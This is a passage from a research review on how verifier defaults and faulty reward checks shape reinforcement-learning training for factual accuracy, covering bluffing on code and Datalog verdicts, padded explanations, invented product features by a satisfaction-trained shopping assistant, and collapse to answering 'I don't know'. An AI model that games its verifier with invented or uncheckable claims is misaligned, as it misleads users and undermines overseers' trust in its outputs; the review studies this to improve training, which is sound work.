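The next table adds this penalty to the 95% example. It assumes that the judge rates ten claims as rich and five as sparse, and that it counts uncheckable claims as detail. Wang and colleagues' judge might not count them, because it assesses richness against reference documents. They also never combined the penalty with a contradiction-only reward.

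| Answer | Contradiction-only reward | Contradiction-only with detail penalty | All claims need support, with detail penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten checkable claims | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Five checkable claims | 0.77 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Five checkable and five uncheckable claims | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.00 |

When every claim needs support, the penalty works as intended, and ten checkable claims now score slightly higher than five. Under the contradiction-only reward, the mixed answer scores much higher than the other two because it is as detailed as the first answer but no more likely to be contradicted than the second.

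Even a tiny bonus can matter when the KL penalty is weak. In the lamp example, suppose the answer with the unrecorded remark gets an extra 0.002 for detail. With β at 0.001, the formula multiplies its odds relative to silence by exp(2), about 7.4, and its share rises from 25% to about 71%. With β at 0.04, the same bonus raises the share only to about 26%. These figures describe the policy that training would reach if it converged. Real runs usually stop earlier, and Chen, Asai and colleagues stopped theirs if performance on any general benchmark fell by more than 10%.

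Which claims the bonus counts matters at least as much as its size. The detail bonus that Chen, Kulikov and colleagues designed at Meta counts only supported claims, so an uncheckable claim does not increase it. Amatya and colleagues point out that the precision term in the same reward also rises with the number of claims, even when precision stays the same. This slight effect comes from the 1 added to the term's denominator. In the earlier example, deleting the three false claims gives 7 ÷ 8, or 0.875. If a lenient verifier counted uncheckable claims as supported, replacing the false claims with uncheckable ones would give 10 ÷ 11, or 0.909. Replacement would then score higher than deletion even without an explicit bonus. The published reward avoids this because it counts claims without evidence as unsupported.

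A bonus for supported claims can also increase unsupported ones. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues raised the weight on detail, which rewards supported claims, from 0 to 0.1 while holding the weight on relevance fixed. Supported claims rose from 29.0 to 44.2 per answer and unsupported claims from 10.8 to 17.0, both increases of more than half. The model seems to have written more overall. VeriScore does not separate false claims from those without evidence, so these counts do not show how many of the extra unsupported claims were uncheckable.

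Wang and colleagues tested a cruder bonus, the number of claims in the answer divided by the number in the original model's answer, capped at 1. This ratio does not depend on evidence. It lengthened answers late in training, but of the three detail terms they compared, it gave the lowest accuracy on all three long-answer benchmarks. Their main reward was strict, so every uncheckable claim still risked the whole accuracy score, a risk that a lenient main reward would remove.

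Wang and colleagues also tried adding a bonus whenever a language model rated the new answer as more informative than the original model's, but this did not noticeably increase the number of claims. They suspect that the judge kept favoring the shorter answers because the original ones contained so many errors. Other judges may be less sensitive to errors. When Chen, Asai and colleagues corrected a factual error in one sample answer, their general-purpose judge raised the answer's score by only 0.1 on a ten-point scale, which suggests that it was mostly rewarding elaboration.

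A policy can also earn such a bonus safely by stating obvious facts. Amatya and colleagues found supported but irrelevant claims in 36% of the biographies from their reproduction of the Meta method, and the reward rose with the number of such claims. Because an obvious fact has a p close to 1, it earns more than an uncheckable claim when support is rewarded more than missing evidence, and the same when the two are rewarded equally.

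Chen, Asai and colleagues came close to testing that tie. They trained a model on their lenient variant of VeriScore, which amounts to factual precision with d = 1. The lenient default allowed the model to invent claims, but they report that it exploited the reward with statements that were factually correct but less relevant.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

A policy has to write uncheckable claims before training can reinforce them. If they appear in 1% of answers, only about 8% of groups of eight answers contain one, and the other groups give no information about them. Bottman and Oblomkov show that the average push from a group is proportional to h(1 − h), where h is the share of answers of one kind. At 1%, this product is about 25 times smaller than at 50%. Rarity is less of an obstacle for ordinary biographical detail, because models already write many such claims that a verifier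 cannot settle. An unusual tactic, such as citing a sealed letter, may take much longer to become common.

The KL penalty limits how far the policy shifts towards uncheckable claims, even when they bring a higher reward. Suppose each answer contains either ten checkable claims or five checkable and five uncheckable ones, and training can change only how often the policy writes each kind. The mixed answer's reward is about 0.175 higher under the contradiction-only reward. If the policy starts by writing the mixed answer 10% of the time, the best policy writes it about 90% of the time with β at 0.04, but only about 39% of the time with β at 0.1.

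The break-even formula also compares average rewards directly, whereas standard GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov show that this division moves the threshold by an amount that depends on group size and on how success rates vary between prompts.

Other parts of the reward may penalize uncheckable claims. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues' bonus for beating a reference answer works against irrelevant padding. Adding it to a reward with only the precision term raised the model's win rate against the original from 43.5% to 54.4%, with almost no loss of supported claims. But a remark about Marlow's lantern room is a relevant reply to "Who was Edda Marlow?", so judging relevance gives no reason to mark it down. Audits that penalize invented claims would act on d directly.

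Finally, p can change during training. A policy that learns more birth years, or learns when it knows them, has less to gain from avoiding the subject. But avoidance may come first. In Wang and colleagues' training on TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, a correct answer earned 1, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. The rate of wrong answers fell steeply in the first 40 steps, and accuracy rose mainly after that.

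## Experiments that pay for a verdict no one can check

Bottman and Oblomkov tested the break-even comparison directly. They trained small models on tasks where one answer earns a fixed reward b without evidence, and another earns a reward r only if the verifier confirms the evidence for it. The reward b is the simplest form of a lenient default.

### Three tasks and a measure of honesty

In the code task, the model reads a specification and a short Python function, then labels the function correct or buggy. A verdict of "buggy" must come with a counterexample, an input on which the function fails. The verifier runs the function and a reference solution on that input. It gives a reward of r if the function crashes or the results differ, and no reward if the results match. A verdict of "correct" receives a reward of b whether or not it is true, because tests cannot show that a program is correct.

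One function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression, but the buggy copy multiplies the step by n − 2 instead of n − 1. With a first term of 1 and a step of 2, it gives 7 as the fifth term instead of 9. A model earns r for submitting this input as a counterexample and b for calling the copy correct, which Bottman and Oblomkov call a *bluff*. An *attempt* is a verdict of "buggy" with a counterexample, valid or not.

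The second task uses Datalog, a simple logic language. Each problem lists facts, if-then rules and a goal. The model can answer that the goal follows from the facts and give a proof, or answer that it does not and list everything that does follow. The verifier can check both kinds of evidence exactly, so it is possible to reward only valid evidence. With that reward, models gave the right verdict on 90% to 99.5% of the problems whose goal does not follow. In the main experiments, Bottman and Oblomkov deliberately also gave a reward of b for answering "it follows" without a valid proof, so that this answer would correspond to "correct" in the code task.

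In the third task, a model solves grade-school maths problems. A right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ. Adding λ to every reward leaves training unchanged and gives the same reward structure as before, with b = λ for declining and r = 1 + λ for a right answer. The safe answer here is "I don't know", and a model that collapses to always giving it says it doesn't know the answers to problems it can solve.

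The models have between 1.5 and 3.8 billion parameters, and training lasted 30 to 200 GRPO steps. *Honesty* is how often the model calls a held-out buggy program buggy, or says that a goal does not follow when it does not. In maths, it is the share of problems the model answers. A run *survives* if honesty is at least 60% at the end and *collapses* if it is at most 20%. The measure counts only verdicts, so a model that called every program buggy would score 100%. The code results therefore also include the share of correct programs that the model calls correct.

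### Where honesty breaks down

Let p be the share of a model's attempts that the verifier accepts before training. An attempt then earns an average reward of pr and a bluff earns b, so GRPO should favour attempts when pr is greater than b. The Qwen coding model starts with p = 0.735, so with b set at 0.3, r has to exceed about 0.41.

The table gives the ratios pr ÷ b on either side of the measured boundary. "Depth" is the number of levels in a Datalog proof. A "sharpened" model has already had a round of training that rewarded only valid evidence, which raised its p.

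| Task and starting model | p | Every run collapsed at | Every run survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, depth 2 | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, depth 2, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, depth 3 | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, depth 3, sharpened | 0.77 | no collapse seen | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen coder | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5 | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Maths with "I don't know" | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

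No run with a ratio above 1 ended in collapse. The brackets are loose, especially for code, and many of their endpoints are based on a single run. The depth-3 Datalog model provides a more precise test. Bottman and Oblomkov trained it at the same payoffs before and after sharpening, which raised its ratio from 0.92 to 1.07. None of the three unsharpened runs survived, while all three sharpened runs did.

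In the maths runs, the break-even penalty for a wrong answer was 2.34. At four times that penalty, the model in both runs collapsed to answering "I don't know" on at least 99% of held-out problems, including every problem that the starting model had solved in all eight of its tries.

All these runs used the version of GRPO that subtracts the group average without dividing by the standard deviation. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that dividing by it would lower the boundary for the depth-2 Datalog model to about 0.77, but they did not train a model that way.

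### The pull of the correct programs

The simple comparison considers only buggy programs, but the training set also contains correct ones, on which "correct" is the right answer. Each of them trains the model to give that verdict more often. Because the same parameters produce the verdict on every program, the habit spreads to the buggy ones. The full condition for a training step to raise honesty is

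p̃r ÷ b > 1 + κ

Here p̃ is the success rate of attempts, weighted towards programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. Programs that always get the same verdict carry no weight. The added term κ is the pull of the correct programs:

κ = s × (Wₒ ÷ Wₜ) × (c ÷ b)

The coupling s measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It is 0 if the two kinds of program are independent and 1 if the model treats them alike. Wₒ measures how unsettled the model's verdicts still are on correct programs, and Wₜ measures the same for buggy ones. The model loses reward c when it calls a correct program buggy, and in the code task c equals b.

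Before training, the Qwen coder has s = 0.89 and Wₒ ÷ Wₜ = 1.04, so κ is about 0.9 and the right-hand side is about 1.9. With p̃ = 0.67, b = 0.3 and r = 0.51, the left-hand side is 0.67 × 0.51 ÷ 0.3, or 1.14. This is above 1, so the simple comparison predicts that honesty survives, but it is well below 1.9, so the first steps should favour bluffing. In training, the share of buggy programs that the coder called buggy fell from 66% to 26% in ten steps and to zero by step 30. Meanwhile, its answers on the correct programs became nearly unanimous, which reduced Wₒ and therefore κ. Honesty began to recover after step 60 and reached 39% by step 100, when training stopped. With r = 1.225, the left-hand side is 2.7, which is above 1.9, and honesty rose from the start, reaching 87% after ten steps.

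Bottman and Oblomkov also trained the coder at r = 0.51 on buggy programs alone, which makes κ zero. The early dip disappeared, and honesty was 92% at step ten, but by step 30 the model was also calling every correct program buggy. This was a single run, but the equation predicts both effects. The dip was much shallower on depth-2 Datalog, where honesty at ratios of 1.07 and 1.25 fell from 99% to between 84% and 94% before recovering.

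The condition gives only the direction of one small step, and it replaces the couplings between individual programs with averages. It cannot be used to predict how long a dip will last, which also depends on the optimizer.

### A race between bluffing and getting better

When the ratio is below 1, every group that contains both answers favours the bluff on average, so attempts become rarer. But the verifier rewards an attempt only if it is valid, so the model also learns to write better ones. Honesty can recover if p rises far enough before attempts disappear.

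To isolate this effect, Bottman and Oblomkov ran a control on Datalog called a *lottery*. It gives each attempt a reward of r with probability equal to the starting model's p, whether or not the evidence is valid. The average reward is the same at the start, but better attempts are no more likely to be rewarded.

At a ratio of 0.95, honesty fell to between 6% and 48% in all four depth-2 runs with the verifier, then recovered to between 68% and 85% by step 160. In all four lottery runs, honesty collapsed to 1% or less. In the runs with the verifier, p had risen from 0.77 to about 0.87, which lifted the ratio above 1. Late attempts in these runs were valid 12 percentage points more often than the starting model's, and about 11 of those points came from better answers rather than skipping hard problems. At a ratio of 0.93, one of two runs with the verifier survived, and at 0.80 none did.

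They also simulated the race to predict the depth-3 runs at 0.92 before they had finished. The simulation predicted that each run with the verifier had a 4% to 13% chance of surviving and that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three runs with the verifier survived, though they ended at 20% to 47% honesty, and all three lottery runs ended near zero. The race can thus be won only in a narrow band below the break-even ratio, and a verifier that checks evidence does not make up for a reward that strongly favours bluffing.

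Checking the evidence matters even when the correct verdict is known. *Beyond the Verdict* (2026) describes a model that judges programs and can use tools to test them. In a diagnostic run, the model was rewarded only for matching the known verdict. The training reward rose, but accuracy on held-out programs stayed between 56% and 58%, and the average number of tool calls fell from 4.9 to less than one. Since 85% of the training programs were faulty, always rejecting them would have earned most of the reward without any testing. The full reward gives most of the credit for a rejection only if the model provides an input that breaks the program.

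### Paying too much for the checked verdict

Raising r as a precaution helps only up to a point, because the coupling works in both directions. A strong push towards "buggy" on buggy programs also pushes the model towards "buggy" on correct ones. From the couplings they measured, Bottman and Oblomkov put the ceiling on r at about 2.2 for both code models. They then trained each model once at r = 2 and once at r = 3.

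| Model | Measure | Before training | Ratio of 2 | Ratio of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen coder | Buggy programs called buggy | 66% | 74% | 93% |
| Qwen coder | Correct programs called correct | 80% | 79% | 45% |
| Phi-3.5 | Buggy programs called buggy | 65% | 66% | 87% |
| Phi-3.5 | Correct programs called correct | 74% | 78% | 52% |

At a ratio of 3, honesty as defined looks excellent, but both models call about half of the correct programs buggy. Half of the test programs are correct and half are buggy, which puts the coder's overall accuracy at 73% before training, about 77% at a ratio of 2, and 69% at a ratio of 3.

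On these models the ceiling lies just above 1 + κ, or about 2.1 in the same units, so designers have almost no room to avoid the early dip without damaging verdicts on correct programs. The depth-2 Datalog model has a predicted ceiling near 4, above every ratio tested, and its answers to problems whose goal follows got hardly any worse.

### Generous first, then cut

A model that has improved its attempts can stay honest at a lower ratio than at the start of training. This suggests starting with a ratio well above 1, continuing to check the evidence, and lowering r once the model's current success rate keeps the ratio above 1.

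Bottman and Oblomkov trained the depth-2 Datalog model for 100 steps at a ratio of 3, which raised p to 0.87. They then cut the ratio to 1.06 for the improved model, using a setting that would have given the starting model a ratio of 0.95. Over the next 100 steps, honesty stayed between 89% and 99% and did not dip deeply as it had in the runs that started at 0.95.

The depth-3 experiment used sharpening as the generous phase. In the three runs that started from the sharpened model, honesty never fell below 67% after the payoff cut and ended between 78% and 82%. In the three runs that began at the lower payoff, it fell to between 4% and 15% and ended between 20% and 47%. The sharpened model had the benefit of 200 extra training steps, and all three of its runs started from the same copy.

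When a lottery replaced the verifier during the generous phase at depth 2, p did not rise. After the cut, honesty fell to 29%, a dip the verifier had prevented, and then recovered to 83%. A generous phase can therefore help without improving the attempts, perhaps because the model's verdicts on the other problems have already settled.

### Bluffing or ignorance

To test whether collapsed models had lost the ability to tell the two kinds of problem apart, Bottman and Oblomkov used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. They fitted it to the depth-2 Datalog model before reinforcement learning, using the activations at the last token of the problem, before the model begins its answer. The probe identified with 99% accuracy whether the goal follows from the facts. They then applied it, unchanged, to ten collapsed models.

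These models claimed that the goal followed in nearly every problem, yet the probe still largely separated the two kinds of problem. Given one random problem whose goal follows and one whose goal does not, it scored the first higher 92% to 99% of the time. However, training had shifted the scores of problems whose goal does not follow towards "it follows", so the probe's original cutoff misclassified 55% to 98% of them.

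The probe result is good evidence against simple ignorance, since the model's activations still contain the information needed for the honest verdict, but the model gives the verdict that earns more reward. One run also supports this: its honesty fell to 6% at step 80 and was back at 81% forty steps later, which would be surprising if the model had had to relearn the task. The probe does not show that the model uses this information when it answers, or that it has anything like an intention to deceive. "Bluffing" here means that the output no longer reflects a distinction that the activations still contain.

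### From verdicts to factual prose

Bottman and Oblomkov did not test open-ended tasks. The closest parallel in prose is *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which studied a shopping assistant trained to maximise customers' immediate satisfaction. Customers could see a product's price but had to ask the assistant about its features. When the assistant had no information about the requested feature, it claimed that the product had it in 20.9% of answers before training and 84.5% after. When the assistant's data showed that the feature was missing, it still claimed the product had it in 11.8% of answers before training and 67.9% after.

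Liang and colleagues also estimated the model's beliefs from the probabilities it gave to multiple-choice answers. After training, its claims matched those beliefs much less closely, and the model seems to have become less truthful rather than more confused about what was true. This resembles the Datalog result, but the incentive was stronger than a lenient default because good news pleased customers, so a false claim could be rewarded more than an honest "I don't know". Each test concerned a single feature, and the figures come from an 8-billion-parameter model.

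A biography contains many claims, which makes the incentive harder to learn. Suppose an answer has ten independent claims, each with a 77% chance of being right, and the reward is the share of claims that count as supported. Under a lenient default, replacing one of them with an uncheckable claim raises the expected reward by 0.023, while chance variation in the other nine typically moves the reward by about 0.13. In an answer with a single claim, the same replacement raises the expected reward by 0.23, compared with a typical variation of 0.42. Training would need roughly ten times as many ten-claim answers to get an equally clear signal. A run of 100 or 200 steps that shows no drift is therefore weak evidence that a longer run would show none.

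The reward for an uncheckable claim may also vary rather than stay fixed at b. Under exclusion, it depends on the other claims. *FARCA* (2026) applies exclusion to the facts in a model's reasoning.

Factual prose also lacks a paired certificate, which in the experiments is a counterexample for every buggy program that the model could find and the verifier can confirm. If the policy invents a remark by Edda Marlow about her lantern room, no search can produce evidence that she never made it. The honest alternatives are to omit the remark, admit uncertainty or state something the verifier can confirm, such as her year of birth. *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards* (2026) treats one-sided checking, in which a verifier can reliably reject some bad answers but cannot certify good ones, as a general problem for reinforcement learning. Its examples include language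 models that search an answer for errors. Binary RAR's contradiction-only reward is also one-sided.

*Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) offers a partial substitute for a certificate. Its reward includes the share of claims that a language-model judge rates as verifiable. This should discourage remarks about private feelings, but a claim that only looks verifiable might still pass, such as one citing an invented letter with a date and an archive number.

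The race is probably harder to win in prose, because practice can make a model better at finding counterexamples but can't teach it Marlow's year of birth. Binary RAR made biographies more accurate mainly by cutting doubtful claims, whereas on Datalog most of the improvement came from better attempts. For facts the model doesn't know, a verifier may raise p little more than the lottery did.

Biographies could also show a pull like the one κ describes. Colourful details about well-documented people are often true and searches often confirm them, so training may reinforce adding such details. The habit could then spread to biographies of poorly documented people. But the coupling might be much weaker than the values close to 1 on code and Datalog, which come from models that begin every answer with one of two verdicts. Biographies have no shared verdict of this kind.

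A policy can also make uncheckable claims in many ways when it writes prose, whereas the code task allows only one. It could cite a private conversation, a lost letter or a minor court case, so blocking one tactic leaves others open.

The probe result carries over least directly, because a Datalog problem contains everything needed to settle the answer and a question about Marlow does not. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) examined short factual completions and found that activations mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. On a Llama model, probes scored 0.91 to 0.93 (0.5 is chance) at separating correct answers from errors with no learned basis, but only 0.58 to 0.69 when the errors came from a real but misleading association, such as placing Barack Obama's birth in Chicago. For the least-known subjects, 94% of answers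 were errors with no learned basis. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) similarly finds that models encode truthfulness differently for facts they know and facts they don't.

A probe might therefore show that a model did not recall a detail about an obscure engineer from anything it had learned, but the detail could still be true. Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, trained linear probes to flag invented names, dates and citations in long answers, and reached 0.87 on the same scale with a 70-billion-parameter model. But they labelled an item as invented whenever a web search found too little information about it, so their probes also learned to flag some details that were true but uncheckable.

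## Why over-crediting and under-crediting do different damage

A lenient default over-credits claims that the policy invented, and a strict one under-credits true claims that the search could not confirm. Experiments with faulty verifiers suggest that these errors often do unequal damage, because a policy can learn to produce whatever the verifier overrates. Estimating how many uncheckable claims are true may therefore not be enough to choose a default. Most of these experiments use arithmetic, code or access rules, but one from 2024 trained models to write biographies.

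### Errors a policy can seek out

Researchers who work on verifiers for mathematics and code call an over-credited wrong answer a false positive and an under-credited right answer a false negative. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed what happens when both occur at random. Their theory depends on one quantity:

J = 1 − false-negative rate − false-positive rate

Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of right answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. Right answers then earn the reward 80% of the time and wrong ones 30%, and J is the difference, 0.5. While J is above zero, right answers earn more on average, so the theory predicts that errors slow training without changing its final result. At zero, the reward carries no information, and below zero, training makes the model worse. Rad and colleagues found the same boundary when they trained a 3-billion-parameter model to write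 Python and flipped some of its rewards at random.

A policy cannot exploit a random error, because nothing it writes makes the error more likely. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) contrast random error with *systematic* error, which depends on something in the question or answer, such as a keyword. They trained two models on sums like 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and built one error at a time into an otherwise perfect verifier.

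| Error built into the verifier | Effect on the model's true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rejects right answers that use a common formatting mark | Rises more slowly, ends about as high |
| Rejects right answers written in English | Rises after a longer delay |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

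The English case is an extreme form of under-crediting, since the verifier at first rejected almost every right answer. Training recovered because one model switched to giving right answers in Chinese, and the other added repetitive English words that caused the language detector to misclassify the text.

Over-crediting did lasting damage. In the runs where accuracy stopped rising early, nearly every answer eventually earned the full reward, which left almost no reward differences within a group for training to use. With "python", the models were rewarded for writing code-like text followed by a made-up result, and they learned to do this instead of the arithmetic.

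Egashira and colleagues trace the outcome to how often the model already shows the overrated behaviour and whether answers that show it tend to be right. Common behaviour led to collapse when it went with wrong answers and to a plateau when it went with right ones. Rare behaviour that went with wrong answers died out. The verifier's initial error rate predicted the outcome poorly. When they halved the range of wrong answers the verifier accepted, so that it passed errors on only one side of the right answer, the initial error rate fell but the results got worse.

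A default for missing evidence produces systematic errors because whether a search finds evidence depends on the subject of the claim, and the policy chooses the subject. If the default is strict, the policy can avoid under-crediting by stating recorded facts, though readers then lose some true but obscure details. A lenient default lets the policy get over-credited for writing about private remarks. Its outputs already commonly include such details before training, so it wouldn't need to discover them.

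The arithmetic results suggest that a lenient default would lead to a plateau more often than a collapse, since an invented remark doesn't stop the policy from giving the right birth year in the same answer. A plateau is still harmful, because if uncheckable claims bring most answers to the full reward, the policy has little left to learn from the checkable ones.

Strict defaults have a similar weakness on subjects where the search finds nothing. Egashira and colleagues point out that a model cannot learn from a domain where the verifier rejects everything.

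### Padding measured against an exact reward

Over-crediting is hard to measure in biography writing because nobody has the true score of every biography that a policy writes during training. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) uses a task whose true score a program can compute. The model reads a request, such as an AI agent's attempt to use a tool, and explains why a list of access rules allows or blocks it. Each request has ten features, including the user's role and the target domain, and the explanation cites the features behind the decision.

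There are only 124,416 possible requests, so a program can go through them all and find every *minimal sufficient reason*. This is a set of features that settles the decision whatever the values of the others, and that would no longer settle it if any feature were missing. The exact reward combines two measures. Precision is the share of cited features that belong to some minimal reason, and recall is the share of a minimal reason that the explanation covers, taking whichever reason it covers best. The reward is

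2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

minus penalties for excessive length and for stating the wrong decision.

Late in one training run, the model cited eight features when three were enough to settle the decision. If the other five belong to no minimal reason, precision is 3 ÷ 8, recall is 1 and the exact score is 0.55. A verifier that checks only whether the cited features settle the decision gives full marks, because the eight include the three that do. Arunkumar and colleagues call this verifier the sufficiency proxy. It is one of seven faulty verifiers they used to train a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps, while the exact verifier scored every answer in parallel. At the start of training, the model's true score on access rules outside the training set was 0.731.

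| Verifier used as the reward | Fault | True score after training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | 0.838 and 0.905 |
| Sufficiency proxy | Doesn't penalise irrelevant features | 0.667 and 0.639 |
| Recall-only proxy | Has no precision term | 0.692 |
| Outcome-only | Checks the decision but not the reasons | 0.714 |
| Random noise, 5% | Misreads each feature's cited status 5% of the time | 0.821 |
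| Random noise, 15% | The same, 15% of the time | 0.678 and 0.648 |
| Random noise, 30% | The same, 30% of the time | 0.641 |
| Coarse categories | Treats related features as the same | 0.844 and 0.806 |
| Outdated rules | Lacks one access rule | 0.875 and 0.840 |
| Language-model judge | A model identifies the cited features | 0.865 |

In the run that ended at 0.667, the sufficiency proxy scored the explanations at 0.940. The number of cited features rose from 6.0 to 7.5 in that run and from 5.1 to 8.6 in another, although the explanations got shorter. The policies padded their explanations with citations, the one quantity the proxy didn't penalise. The recall-only proxy had the same effect. Its score was 0.974 when the true score was 0.692, and citations rose from 6.1 to 7.4.

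The outcome-only verifier instead gave nearly every explanation the same score, because nearly all of them stated the right decision. As a result, the model learned nothing from 137 of the 150 training steps.

Under-crediting sometimes did harm too. Random noise of 15% or 30% made the verifier score explanations below their true worth, and it lowered the true score about as much as the sufficiency proxy did. The verifier with outdated rules under-credited explanations even more, scoring them more than 0.3 too low by the end of training, but it did no measurable harm. It ranked most explanations correctly, and training with GRPO-style advantages depends mainly on rankings within a group.

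The claim that over-crediting does more damage therefore concerns damage per ranking mistake. Arunkumar and colleagues fitted

damage ≈ β × selection error × share of steps with a usable signal

Damage is the true score lost compared with exact training. Selection error is the probability that the verifier prefers the worse of two explanations. The constant β was 1.81 for verifiers that over-credit on average, about 2.3 times the value of 0.77 for those that under-credit.

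Developers can measure selection error before training by auditing the verifier on test explanations whose citations are known exactly. The test set includes faithful, padded and wrong explanations, and the audit compares the faulty verifier's scores with the exact ones. It also records the *signed gap*, the average amount by which the verifier scores too high or too low. The sufficiency proxy had a selection error of 0.208, while the outcome-only verifier had an error of 0.504 and ranked no better than chance.

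The language-model judge was a useful test of the audit. Because the judge overrated the model's explanations at the start of training, Arunkumar and colleagues informally expected the model to exploit it. The audit instead found that the judge tended to under-credit slightly and had a selection error of only 0.090, and the judge trained the model about as well as the exact reward did.

They then repeated the work with new code, a second base model and several training set-ups. The sufficiency proxy lowered the true score in all ten replication runs, and in seven of them by more than two standard errors. The loss was smaller than in the original experiment, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with an average of 0.218. Over-crediting again did more damage per ranking mistake. The ratio between the two values of β was 3.2, but its size is very uncertain, with an interval from 1.0 to 10.5.

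Differences in the number of trained parameters, numerical precision and training length did not explain the smaller losses. The model's initial skill mattered in one comparison, where the loss rose from 0.017 to 0.087 with a better starting version of Phi-3.5-mini, perhaps because a weak model is worse at finding the behaviour that the proxy overrates.

Irrelevant reasons are like uncheckable claims in that a policy can add either without penalty. But a padded explanation lists features that had no bearing on the decision, whereas an uncheckable claim may be relevant and false. Padding can also raise the sufficiency score, because each extra feature makes the explanation more likely to include a sufficient set. Counting uncheckable claims as supported creates a similar incentive, while a contradiction-only reward such as Binary RAR just doesn't penalize them. The experiment is therefore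 better evidence about defaults that reward missing evidence than about defaults that ignore it.

### Reward models that overrate unfamiliar facts

The biography experiment in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate* (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) also compared over-crediting with a more cautious reward. The researchers wanted to train Llama 2 7B with FActScore, but found it too slow and expensive to run on every answer. They instead trained reward models to predict its results, with 2 points for each correct fact and −3 for each incorrect one. These reward models did not look anything up, so they could only estimate whether unfamiliar facts were correct.

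How the reward models scored unfamiliar claims depended on their training examples. The *standard* reward model learned from answers by GPT-3.5, some of which contained true facts that Llama 2 had not learned. Because this reward model was built on Llama 2, those facts were unfamiliar to it too, and it learned to give unfamiliar claims high scores, in effect a lenient default. The *conservative* reward model learned from Llama 2's own answers, which were usually wrong on unfamiliar subjects, so it learned to give unfamiliar claims low scores, in effect a strict default.

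The table gives the share of facts that FActScore counted as true after training.

| Training | Biographies | Film and book plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Reinforcement learning with the standard reward model | 0.53 | 0.54 |
| Reinforcement learning with the conservative reward model | 0.64 | 0.80 |

An answer should lose 3 points for an invented fact. If the reward model mistakes the invention for a true fact, the answer gains 2 points instead, and training encourages more inventions of that kind. Underrating a true fact encourages the policy to leave it out, which loses information but adds no falsehood. Little information was lost in these experiments. The two policies wrote about the same number of true facts, and the one trained with the conservative reward model wrote far fewer false ones.

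However, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the direction of error. The conservative model avoided the standard model's large overestimates, but it was also trained on answers much closer to the ones it later scored. Part of its advantage may therefore come from better accuracy rather than caution. FActScore's "false" facts also include an unknown number that are true but uncheckable.

### When under-crediting costs more

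Several studies reach a different conclusion about which error matters more. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* (Mitsuhashi and colleagues, 2026) trained models of 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school maths and added controlled errors to the reward. Accuracy fell faster with false negatives than with false positives. Sampling more answers per question did not close the gap with error-free training, contrary to what Rad and colleagues' theory would suggest.

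Real verifiers for mathematics also often under-credit. *TinyV* (2025) describes a case where two rule-based checkers rejected a correct answer because its form differed from the reference. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies on verifier errors, reports that 38.5% of the rejected answers in *TinyV*'s audit were correct. Repairing such mistakes raised the average score after training from 51.82 to 54.46.

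*Multilingual Verifier Bias in RLVR* (2026) says false negatives are more damaging than false positives. It tested three models with an exact-match checker that never accepted a wrong answer but rejected right ones more often in some languages than in others. Which language was affected depended on how each model formatted its answers. In training, these rejections would discourage correct answers in one language in particular. That is a good reason to fix the checker, but the test produced no false positives to compare with the false negatives, so it cannot show which kind of error does more damage.

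Other results suggest that training tolerates considerable random error. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write code and sometimes reversed the test results for an entire group of answers. At rates up to 20%, the final score stayed within one percentage point of error-free training, though at 20% the interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points. At that rate, the advantages are correct in 80% of groups and exactly reversed in the other 20%, so on average 60% of the signal remains. Errors on individual answers did more harm at the same rate because they scramble the ranking within a group.

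Plesner and colleagues caution that their random errors do not represent a verifier's persistent blind spots. When they replaced the tests with a 4-billion-parameter language-model judge, the rewards it gave kept rising while the true score peaked at 0.704 and then fell. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, the true score peaked at 0.871, close to the 0.900 of error-free training. Both judges accepted over 90% of correct work, but the smaller one accepted more faulty work. This fits the case against over-crediting, although each result comes from a single run and the judges differed in other ways.

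Even when errors are random, false positives can do more damage than false negatives. Gupta and Joshi compare two of Rad and colleagues' coding experiments in which J was 0.3. The model scored 16.0 when most errors were false negatives and 14.6 when most were false positives, compared with 20.8 without errors.

GRPO's division by the standard deviation could explain why the answer varies. Suppose one verifier rejects 60% of right answers and accepts 10% of wrong ones, and a second rejects 10% of right answers and accepts 60% of wrong ones. J is 0.3 for both. If the model is right 15% of the time, the rewards have a standard deviation of 0.35 under the first verifier and 0.48 under the second. Dividing 0.3 by each gives right answers an average lead over wrong ones of 0.85 under the first and 0.63 under the second. If the model is right 85% of the time, the two leads swap. False positives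 would slow a weak model more, and false negatives would slow a strong one more. Mitsuhashi and colleagues' result would fit this pattern if their models already solved most of the problems.

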